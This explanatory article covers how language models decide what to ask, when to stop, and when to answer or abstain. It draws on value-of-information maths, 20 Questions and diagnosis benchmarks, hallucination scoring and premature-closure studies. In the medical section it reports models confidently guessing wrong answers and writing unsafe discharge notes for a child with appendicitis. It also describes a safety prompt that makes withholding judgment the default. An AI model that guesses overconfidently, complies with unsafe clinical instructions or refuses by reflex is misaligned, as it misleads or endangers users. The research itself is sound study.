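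After a positive result from the logs, the memory check provides fewer bits of information than the log check did but saves more than eight times as much. The assistant's credence is 0.63, just above the 0.6 threshold for rolling back, so it would decide not to roll back if it found that memory use had not climbed. At a credence of 0.30, the same check is worth nothing, because even a climb in memory use would raise the credence only to 0.56 and the assistant would still leave the release alone.

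Information gain is still more convenient when the aim is only to identify something, or when nobody knows yet which decisions the answer will be used for. Calculating it requires only credences and likelihoods, while calculating the value of information also requires an estimate of how bad each mistake would be.

### The stopping rule

Let L(p) be the expected cost of the better action at credence p, which here is the smaller of 6 × (1 − p) and 4 × p. A check is then worth

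value = L(p) − Σ P(answer) × L(p after that answer)

The expected saving is never negative, because the assistant can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. If a check costs c, the assistant should make it when the expected saving is greater than c, and act when no remaining check passes that test. A check has no value if none of its possible answers would change the action. No amount of checking can save more than L(p), because even certainty only reduces the expected cost to zero.

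The saving has to include what later checks could add. Suppose each check costs 0.3. Reading the logs saves only 0.12 by itself, so an assistant that looks one step ahead would stop at once and leave the release. But finding the error would make the memory check worth 1.03. The full rule takes this into account:

V(p) = the smaller of L(p) and c + Σ P(answer) × V(p after that answer)

V(p) is the expected cost of deciding well from credence p onwards, and the second term uses the available check that minimizes it. The assistant works backwards from the last possible check. At a credence of 0.63, checking memory use adds 0.3 to a remaining expected cost of 1.18, for a total of 1.48, which is less than the 2.21 for acting at once. At 0.10, acting at once has an expected cost of 0.39, and no check can lower it. Reading the logs at 0.30 therefore has an expected total cost of 0.3 + 0.38 × 1.48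 + 0.62 × 0.39, or 1.10. That is less than 1.20, so the assistant should read them. With many possible questions this calculation becomes very large, so practical systems usually calculate only one step ahead.

Overconfidence makes a model stop asking questions too early. The assistant that jumps to 0.95 confidence after the log error would roll back whatever the memory check showed, so it values that check at zero instead of 1.03.

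### How BED-LLM chooses a question

In the button game that Guiomar and colleagues used, more reasoning did little for models' choice of evidence. BED-LLM, the system that divides the work in 20 Questions between a language model and a program, calculates the choice. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, describe a cycle of five steps:

1. The language model proposes a varied batch of candidates for the hidden item. It then estimates how likely each earlier answer would be if that candidate were correct, and the program discards any candidate that makes an earlier answer too improbable. It treats the survivors as equally likely.
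2. The language model sees the survivors and proposes questions that would split them into roughly equal groups.
3. For every pairing of a candidate and a question, the language model gives the probability of each answer. The program uses these to estimate each question's expected information gain.
4. The program asks the question with the highest estimate.
5. It adds the answer to the record and starts again. If only one candidate is left, it guesses that one.

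The third step uses a second formula for information gain, which always gives the same result as the first:

gain = entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer once the hidden item is known

For the log check, the assistant's prediction has an entropy of 0.958 bits, and 0.722 bits would remain even if it knew the cause, because the logs are an imperfect sign of it. The difference is again 0.236 bits. In an example from Choudhury and colleagues, the hidden item is a famous man born in the 20th century. Asking whether he is European scores 0.97 − 0.17, or 0.80 bits. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88, or 0.01 bits. Both answers are hard to predict, but knowing who the man is would barely help predict the second. Several earlier systems ignored the subtracted term and would have rated the two questions about equally.

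Choudhury and colleagues tested six models without a reasoning mode on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. Another model, or a copy of the same one, answered the questions. On average, BED-LLM's success rate was 37 percentage points higher than that of a model that simply asked its own questions. The table gives GPT-4o's success rates after 20 questions.

| GPT-4o | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
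|---|---|---|---|
| Asks its own questions | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Writes down its thinking before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Picks the most even split of the candidates | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM, without discarding candidates | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| BED-LLM, but the model judges which question is best | 70% | 50% | 42% |

Discarding inconsistent candidates made the most difference. GPT-4o often proposed candidates that contradicted answers it had already received, and it became overconfident early, so the program calculated good questions for the wrong list of candidates. In the last row, which tests the choice of question more directly, the model saw the same candidates and proposed questions as the full system but picked worse questions than the calculation did.

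These models are old by late 2026, and Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models did as well with a single prompt as with their rebuilt version of BED-LLM. BED-LLM also treats every question as equally burdensome and stops only when it has one candidate left or runs out of questions. A model helping a user has no such fixed limit and has to judge when it has enough information.

### Testing whether models know what is missing

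The simplest test of whether a model can choose what to ask leaves out exactly one necessary fact. In *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), the model has to pick the question that would supply it. OpenAI's o1-preview picked the right question for 98% of school mathematics problems written as equations and 91% of those written in words, but for only 50% of logic problems and 42% of planning problems. Every problem needs only one question, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model knows when to stop asking.

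*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to problems with several missing facts. Its benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, gene regulation, medicine and general knowledge. Each problem has variables, rules that connect them, some known values and a target to work out. A set of unknown variables is sufficient if learning their values would determine the target, whatever those values are. The number of missing facts, k, is the size of the smallest sufficient set.

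Suppose an animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking about gills, eggs and feathers will always identify it, but no two of these questions always will, so k is 3. This is the number of questions the model must be prepared to ask, though it may need fewer in a particular case. If the animal has gills, for example, it is the shark and the model can stop.

Huang and colleagues score sufficiency separately from accuracy. A model reaches final sufficiency if the facts it has collected leave only one possible answer, whether or not it then gives that answer. Accuracy is a poor substitute because models can guess. On MediQ, an earlier medical benchmark, a model with 30 billion parameters answered 60% to 70% of cases correctly from the incomplete opening information. MT-InfoSeek makes guessing less useful by repeating each problem with the same opening facts but different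 hidden answers. On the logic problems, models answered correctly when the researchers supplied all the missing values, so their failures there came from not collecting the facts.

The main models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, two Qwen3 reasoning models and gpt-oss-20B, and some tests included others such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the logic problems, they wrongly answered that nothing was missing in only 0.6% of cases, but when two or more facts were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time. When exactly two were missing, the options included two lower numbers and two higher ones, and the models chose a lower number more than four times as often as a higher one.

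Naming the missing facts was even harder. No model picked the exact set in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or more than 20% with three. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little. A prompt that only reminds a model to check whether it has enough information therefore targets a step that models already do well.

When the models could ask one question per turn and see the answer, they often stopped before they had enough information. On the logic and gene problems, asking the same total number of questions over several turns usually worked better than asking them in one batch. Theory predicts this because an answer can change which question is worth asking next, just as the logs can change whether the memory check is worth running. But on the easier mathematics problems, a limit of one question per turn made some models stop too soon and guess, when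 they would have asked for everything at once if allowed.

A poor first question did little harm if the second was useful. Huang and colleagues compared conversations in which the first question was useful with ones in which the first was useless but the second was useful. Final sufficiency differed by at most 5 percentage points in 12 of 14 models and by at most 10 in the other two. Because the comparison excludes conversations that began with two useless questions, it measures the harm of one wasted turn, not how often a model recovers from a bad start.

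Across models, the usefulness of the first three questions correlated at 0.60 with final sufficiency when one fact was missing, and hardly at all when three were. The correlation between the number of turns and final sufficiency rose from 0.19 to 0.66. Part of that rise comes from the task itself, because a model that asks two questions can't have collected three facts. But it also fits the other results, in which models underestimate how much information they need and then stop too early. Models whose first-turn reasoning mentioned the relevant variables were more likely to recover from a bad first question, while general remarks that information was missing made almost no difference.

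In two of the subjects, collecting the right facts isn't always enough. The medical problems follow decision trees from clinical guidelines, where one finding determines which examination comes next. For pelvic pain, the doctor first has to establish whether it is acute or chronic. Models that asked in the wrong order gave less accurate answers even when they had obtained every necessary fact. In 20 Questions, models whose questions had similar expected information gain differed widely in how often they named the item. When Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished conversation and asked each for the answer, stronger models did better. Most models ruled out many candidates quickly at first, then had trouble telling the last few similar ones apart.

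MT-InfoSeek counts any stop before a settled answer as too early. Under the value-of-information rule, stopping before then is often right, as when the outage assistant finds no log error and stops with its credence in the release at 0.10. The models here didn't have that justification, because they could ask questions without penalty. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark can't test whether the same models would judge well if the penalty varied from question to question.

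### Diagnosis with tests that cost money

Doctors have to decide which tests are worth their cost. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients step by step and has to account for the cost of its tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% correctly and the physicians 47%.

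*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, begins each case with a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. At every turn, the system being tested asks the patient questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A second model, the gatekeeper, holds the full record and releases only what the system requests. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the true one.

A preprint by the same team, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes how the system chooses tests. One language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses with probabilities, and revises it after each finding. The second chooses up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between these diagnoses. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could rule it out. The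 fourth proposes cheaper tests that would give the same information and rejects expensive ones that would reveal little. The fifth checks for errors. The panel commits to a diagnosis once its certainty passes a threshold.

These roles follow the theory loosely. The model judges in words which tests are worth their price, whereas BED-LLM calculates a value for each. A certainty threshold is a cruder stopping rule than comparing what a test would save with what it costs. A test that separates two remaining diagnoses has little value if both call for the same treatment, even when the panel is split evenly between them. Another test may be worthwhile even at 95% certainty if one of the remaining diagnoses is deadly and treatable.

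The preprint's results come from an earlier version that ran on OpenAI's o3, so they differ from those in *Science*, but they show what the panel adds to the underlying model.

| 2025 preprint | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
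| Physicians without reference materials | 19.9% | $2,963 |

The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent of the 304 cases. With o3, a single panel raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points and cut costs by 40%, so most of the benefit came from avoiding unnecessary tests. Nori and colleagues found that o3 alone tended to order tests that made sense for the diagnoses it was considering, with little regard for how much each would reduce its uncertainty per dollar. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. o3 fixed on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons in the first round and asked the patient, who admitted drinking the sanitizer. A confirming test brought the total to $795. The benchmark's pricing favours asking questions, because a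 visit costs a flat $300 however many it includes.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), describes a similar case from the *Science* study. A patient had weak legs, repeated falls, bruises, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 alone ordered several tests for nerve disorders and ended with a vague mixture of causes. The panel linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and found scurvy.

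A simulation leaves out much of what makes testing decisions hard. Every patient in the preprint's cases had something seriously wrong, so the study could not measure how often the system would find disease where there was none. Such cases also favor a system that orders tests freely, because there is always something to find. The emergency cases in the later study come from hospital records and are closer to ordinary practice. Dollar costs also omit pain, risk, and the danger of waiting for a result while the patient gets worse. Those could change which test is best as well as when to stop.

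At first, the gatekeeper replied that a result was not available if the published case did not include that test, so the system and the physicians could tell they were on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent plausible results. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis. However, the gatekeeper has access to the correct diagnosis when it invents a result, and the physicians did not measure whether its results mislead as often as real tests do. Li, Li and Li (2026) point out in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations* that the point at which a diagnostic model stops asking depends on the simulator's replies and the rules of the exercise as well as on the model, and that overall benchmark scores make these influences hard to separate.

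The comparison with physicians is also uneven. The 21 physicians in the preprint were generalists who could not look anything up, consult colleagues or refer such patients to a specialist, as they could in practice. The *Science* study removed one of these handicaps by allowing reference materials. Microsoft now plans a study with an American medical centre in which real patients will talk to the system directly.

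## Answering, hedging or holding back

Once no further question is worth asking, a model can answer, answer while stating its doubt, or abstain. Abstaining means declining to answer because the evidence or the model's knowledge is insufficient.

### The abstention threshold

An exam that penalizes mistakes turns this choice into a short calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the examiner picks. A model whose credence in its best answer is p can expect to score

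p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so t is the credence above which answering pays. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer loses 1 point, and the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses 9 points, so one mistake wipes out nine right answers.

| Credence in the best answer | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
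|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | +0.40 | −0.20 | −5.00 |
| 0.70 | +0.70 | +0.40 | −2.00 |
| 0.95 | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.50 |

A model with a credence of 0.70 should therefore answer under the smaller penalty and abstain under the larger one. The table also shows when overconfidence lowers a model's score. Suppose a model puts its credence at 0.95 but is right only 70% of the time. At t = 0.5 its overconfidence does no harm, because answering is the better choice at either probability. At t = 0.9 its stated credence implies an average gain of half a point per question, but it actually loses an average of 2 points.

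Outside an exam, the threshold t depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the example that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. A low threshold suits a programming assistant whose code will go through automatic tests, because failed attempts are easy to catch. For the outage assistant, abstaining meant calling the on-call engineer at a loss of 2, which was the best option for credences between 0.5 and 0.67.

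### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which sets t, the confidence threshold for answering, to zero. A guess with a 1% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.01, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a main reason models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, so they end up selecting for guessing.

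OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question in SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer mistakes, but its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's.

The falsehoods originate earlier, in the initial training on text. Kalai and colleagues show that any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's rate of false statements is then at least roughly twice its error rate as a classifier. Models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from that training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains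 no errors. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match how often each kind of text occurs, and later training can break that match. A model can also avoid these errors by abstaining, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the penalty for wrong answers to the questions in existing tests, so that it is clear when a model should guess. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all at default settings. They also added a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The net score in the table is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule for t = 0.5.

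| | Right / wrong, one answer | Right / wrong, with the check | Net score with the stakes stated, one answer | Net score with the stakes stated, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by two thirds but also removed some right ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models, but it raised every model's net score. Stating the stakes also helped without the check, raising Grok 4's net score from 0.02 to 0.22.

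The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that the idea behind this work is not new. Kalai and colleagues largely agree. They call error penalties a classic approach and claim as their own contribution only the stated penalty and the plan to add it to mainstream tests.

A more serious objection is that neither the mathematics nor the experiment measures how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from developers trying to maximize accuracy. The mathematics proves that a model that maximizes accuracy should never abstain, and the experiment shows that a different score would favor a particular check. Testing the causal claim would require training the same model twice, with and without a penalty for errors.

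Stating the stakes also can't help a model much if its credences are wrong. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Real users also rarely state a penalty, and Kalai and colleagues accept that a model which follows stated thresholds perfectly may still misjudge how much a mistake would harm a user who doesn't mention the stakes.

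### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test from an independent company that compares models. It asks factual questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The denominator excludes right answers, so the rate measures what a model does when it fails to give the right answer. A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false.

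| | Reasoning effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Max | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The two OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier.

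These rates are easy to misread because the denominator leaves out correct answers. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 8, while another gets 40 right, gets 6 wrong and declines 54. The first model's guessing rate is 12/20, or 60%, and the second's is 6/60, or 10%. Yet 13% of the answers each model gives are wrong, so a user has the same reason to trust an answer from either. The first model also answers twice as many questions correctly.

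Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort is close to the first model. It has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it must get about 12% of the questions wrong. Out of every 100 questions, then, there are 21 it doesn't get right, and it answers about 12 of those incorrectly, a guessing rate of roughly 57%. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy, so its 59% guessing rate also applies to a fairly small set of questions. A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

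Effort settings complicate the comparison further. Argon's top setting is high, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), so its 4% can fairly be compared with the others' results at max. Carbon's rate nearly triples between medium and high effort, possibly because longer reasoning turns up a plausible answer to questions the model would otherwise have declined. But Fable 5.2 shows no such trend, since the same subtraction puts its wrong answers at 12% or 13% at each of its three highest settings.

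When GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't know an obscure fact, it gives a wrong answer more often than it admits ignorance or gives a partial answer, while Gemini 4 Argon almost always declines. Which policy is better depends on t, the confidence required before answering. The net score subtracts one point per wrong answer, so a model with a credence of 0.6 should guess. A lawyer who needs a threshold of 0.9 should prefer a model that declines more often, provided that it declines the right questions.

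AA-Omniscience counts towards Artificial Analysis' main ranking, so at least one prominent leaderboard now penalizes wrong answers, the incentive Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis attributes part of Argon's rise in that ranking to fewer hallucinations. But OpenAI and Anthropic models on the same leaderboard still guess about half the time or more, because greater knowledge can also raise a model's rank.

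A developer's published "hallucination rate" may measure something different from other figures with that name. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post gave GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then changed it to 2% the same afternoon. Such a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked and what the denominator was.

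### Holding back in medicine

Doctors use the term premature closure for settling on a diagnosis or plan before they have enough information. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026), Handler, Bedi and Shah at Stanford tested five models for premature closure on three types of task. All five models are now behind the newest ones.

For the first, they took multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which draws on American medical licensing exams, and AfriMed-QA, which draws on African medical schools. They removed the correct option from half of the questions and told the models to pick the best answer or abstain if no option was appropriate. On the altered questions, choosing any of the remaining options counts as an error.

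The second task used 861 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with physician-written scoring criteria. Some conversations left out details a doctor would need, some described possible emergencies, and some contained all the necessary information. The third task used 191 messages that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers. In both tasks, a second model judged whether each reply had committed to an answer too early.

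Each model ran once with a plain prompt and once with a safety prompt. The table gives each model's rate of premature closure with the plain prompt, then with the safety prompt.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, correct option removed | 81% → 65% | 64% → 42% | 55% → 48% | 75% → 29% | 78% → 53% |
| AfriMed-QA, correct option removed | 82% → 66% | 68% → 47% | 53% → 45% | 73% → 34% | 74% → 48% |
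| HealthBench | 25% → 19% | 21% → 16% | 34% → 28% | 24% → 16% | 45% → 38% |
| Messages designed to provoke unsafe answers | 59% → 51% | 74% → 54% | 77% → 62% | 90% → 76% | 91% → 82% |

The models' rankings changed from task to task, which suggests that the results reflect more than one tendency. Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst of the five when the correct option was missing and the best at resisting the provocative messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best on the first task and second worst on HealthBench. Handler and colleagues instead read all of these results as one tendency to answer when the safer response is to stop, ask or escalate.

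The tasks require different abilities. When the correct option is missing, the case description is still complete, and a model may be able to identify the diagnosis. It has to detect that its answer isn't listed and override the usual exam rule that one option is right. When a patient leaves out details, the model must identify what is missing and judge whether it would change the advice. Of the three tasks, only this one closely matches stopping too early when questions are allowed.

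An unsafe request may contain all the information a model needs to recognize the danger. One message described a five-year-old with fever and the classic signs of appendicitis, then told the model to write notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes under both prompts, and sometimes named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 mentioned the risk but went along with the plan. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. The models that named appendicitis had the right diagnosis but did not act on it, so better calibration would not have helped.

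Models answered prematurely on an average of 30% of HealthBench questions, but the rate varied widely with the type of question. By design, a direct answer to any of the 250 questions with sufficient context could not count as premature, and the rate on the other 611 was about 42%. Models answered without asking in 81% of cases on average when details were missing and nothing suggested danger, but they failed to escalate in only 19% when the missing details could point to an emergency. Handler and colleagues conclude that models react more to signs of urgency than to missing information, which fits these figures well.

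But the 81% probably overstates the harm, because the judge counted any direct answer that didn't ask for clarification as premature in these low-risk cases. In one, a patient described recurring hand tremors, and Grok 3 listed possible causes and gave interim advice before recommending follow-up care. That reply scored only 0.08 on the physicians' criteria, but it is much less dangerous than sending home a child with appendicitis.

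The judging adds some uncertainty. GPT-5.4 judged the replies for the main results and was also the tested model with the lowest rate on HealthBench. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the same replies, and the two judges agreed fairly well after allowing for chance (a kappa of 0.685, where 1 is perfect agreement). Any single rate could still be wrong, but judging error is unlikely to explain differences as large as those between the tasks.

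The safety prompts helped in every test, but their drawbacks varied. In the multiple-choice tests, average error fell from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most but also answered fewer of the intact questions correctly, so part of its gain came from abstaining too readily. The other four models lost only 1 percentage point of accuracy on those questions on average. The multiple-choice prompt included the statement "it is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess", which sets no threshold for answering and, read literally, would justify never answering.

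On HealthBench the rate fell by 4 to 8 points. The models asked for clarification or escalated in 3.5% of the cases with sufficient context under either prompt, so the improvement did not come from a general reluctance to answer. The smaller effect may reflect the prompt's wording. The prompt for open-ended questions told models to recommend immediate care in emergencies and to express uncertainty, but it did not tell them to ask the patient anything, and it did not mention unsafe instructions. On the provocative messages the rates fell by 9 to 20 points, but every model still gave an inappropriate answer more than half the time.

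### Words and numbers for doubt

A model that does answer has to convey how confident it is. Most people express doubt with words such as "likely", which are easy to read but mean different things to different readers. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, described an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). An intelligence estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

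Defining words such as "likely" doesn't ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, David Budescu and colleagues (2009) asked volunteers what probabilities sentences with these terms conveyed. The volunteers' estimates were closer to 50% than the definitions allow, even when they could consult the definitions. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought the estimates closer to the intended meaning.

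The vagueness of words like "likely" matters when a decision depends on a threshold. "The release is likely at fault" could mean 0.55 to one engineer and 0.80 to another, so they would disagree about a rollback that is worthwhile only above 0.6. A number avoids this problem but can suggest more precision than the model has. It can also sound absurd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a model that says it is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday, where "I don't know" would be better. A number with a word beside it, such as "likely, about 65%", is a sensible default when someone will act on the answer.

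Expressing doubt changes how much readers rely on an answer. Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with first-person doubt, participants agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers themselves, apparently because they followed fewer wrong ones, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

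When a model's answer doesn't show how confident the model is, readers rely on poor substitutes such as length. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they saw the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's confidence, measured by its token probabilities, readers judged accuracy better.

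A language model's hedging is only as reliable as its estimate of how likely it is to be right. A caveat at the start of every answer doesn't help readers choose which answers to check.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, has for years included a ranking of outcomes. From best to worst, the full ranking was a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues condense it to a right answer, no answer and a wrong answer.

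That order matches the one given by the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. If "confident" means 0.95 and "hedged" means 0.6, a confident answer has a penalty of 0.0025 when right and 0.90 when wrong, and a hedged answer has 0.16 when right and 0.36 when wrong. An abstention, treated as a credence of 0.5, has a penalty of 0.25, which is between the two hedged results. But the ranking sets no threshold. It places a wrong answer below an abstention without specifying how far below, so it fits a t of 0.1 as well as a t of 0.99. Kalai and colleagues call it vague for this reason.

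In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency, and dropped much of its detailed style guidance. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The change gives the model even more discretion over when to abstain.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 treats calibration as part of honesty. It says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant, and express no more or less confidence than it has. It also criticizes needless caveats and noncommittal answers given out of caution, and counts deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. It gives no numerical confidence threshold for answering or hedging.

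Both companies can reasonably decline to set a single threshold, because the right one varies with the stakes. But this means that anyone checking a model against these documents must first choose a threshold. The guessing rates of 50% and 59% don't by themselves prove that Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra breaks its developer's rules. A wrong answer marked as a guess would comply better with those rules than one stated flatly, but both count equally toward the rate.

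### A well-written answer

An engineer deciding what to do about the outage could use a reply like this after the assistant has found the log error:

> The new release is probably the cause of the outage, at about 63%. The logs contain an error that appears in 80% of outages caused by a release and 20% of other outages, but only 30% of past outages were caused by a release, so this is far from certain. I suggest checking memory use before rolling back. If it began to climb just after the release, the probability rises to about 84%, and rolling back is the better choice. If it didn't, the probability falls to about 36%, and keeping the release is better.

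The best estimate comes first, expressed as both a word and a number. The reason for doubt is specific enough for the engineer to correct, so someone who knows that this error is a routine warning can discard the 63% at once. The last three sentences contain the one observation that would change the decision and the action to take in each case. If nobody can check memory use in time, the assistant should recommend calling the on-call engineer.

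A reply that "the release may be responsible, although other factors could be involved" would be true whether the chance that the release is responsible was 5% or 95%. The assistant can't be wrong if it says this, but it doesn't help the engineer decide what to do.

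## Fixing on an early interpretation during a long task

An agent working on an outage may take fifty steps or more, and at each step it reads the text from its earlier steps. A guess it wrote at step 2 is usually still in the prompt at step 40.

Suppose the outage assistant finds the log error, correctly puts the probability that the release is at fault at 0.63, and writes "cause: faulty release" in its notes. The note omits the 0.37 probability of another cause. If the assistant later mistakes the note for separate evidence, it counts the log error twice, as with the copy on another dashboard, and its credence rises to 0.87. If it makes the same mistake again, its credence reaches 0.96.

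The guess also affects where the assistant looks. Suppose that, without checking the network, it searches the files that the release changed for ten warning signs. Each sign appears in 80% of outages caused by a release and 20% of others, independently of the rest. Even if the release did not cause the outage, there is an 89% chance that at least one sign will turn up. If the assistant records only that it found at least one, the finding has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, rather than the 4 for a single sign checked alone.

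An agent has to act at some point, so settling on an explanation is not in itself a fault. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, reserve the term premature commitment for cases where settling early prevents useful revision. An assistant that finds both the log error and the rise in memory use has good reason to keep blaming the release, but one that finds no rise in memory use and explains away its absence has committed prematurely. To demonstrate premature commitment, a researcher needs to show that available evidence should have changed the answer and that the early answer kept the agent from using it, and few experiments show both.

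### Instructions that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence. They took about 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. One model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message to the model being tested. In one example, the user first asks when a boy will be ready for a snowball fight, then reveals over later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will give three hours, but the right answer is five.

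The study tested 15 models on six tasks, with ten runs per instruction, and every model did worse on every task when the instructions came in pieces. Scores fell by 39% on average. When the models received all the pieces at once in a list, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The table shows scores out of 100 for three of the stronger models, all of them old by late 2026. The score before each arrow is for the whole instruction given at once, and the score after it is for the instruction given in pieces.

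| | Python code | Database queries | Tool calls | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97 → 73 | 93 → 46 | 95 → 63 | 92 → 71 |
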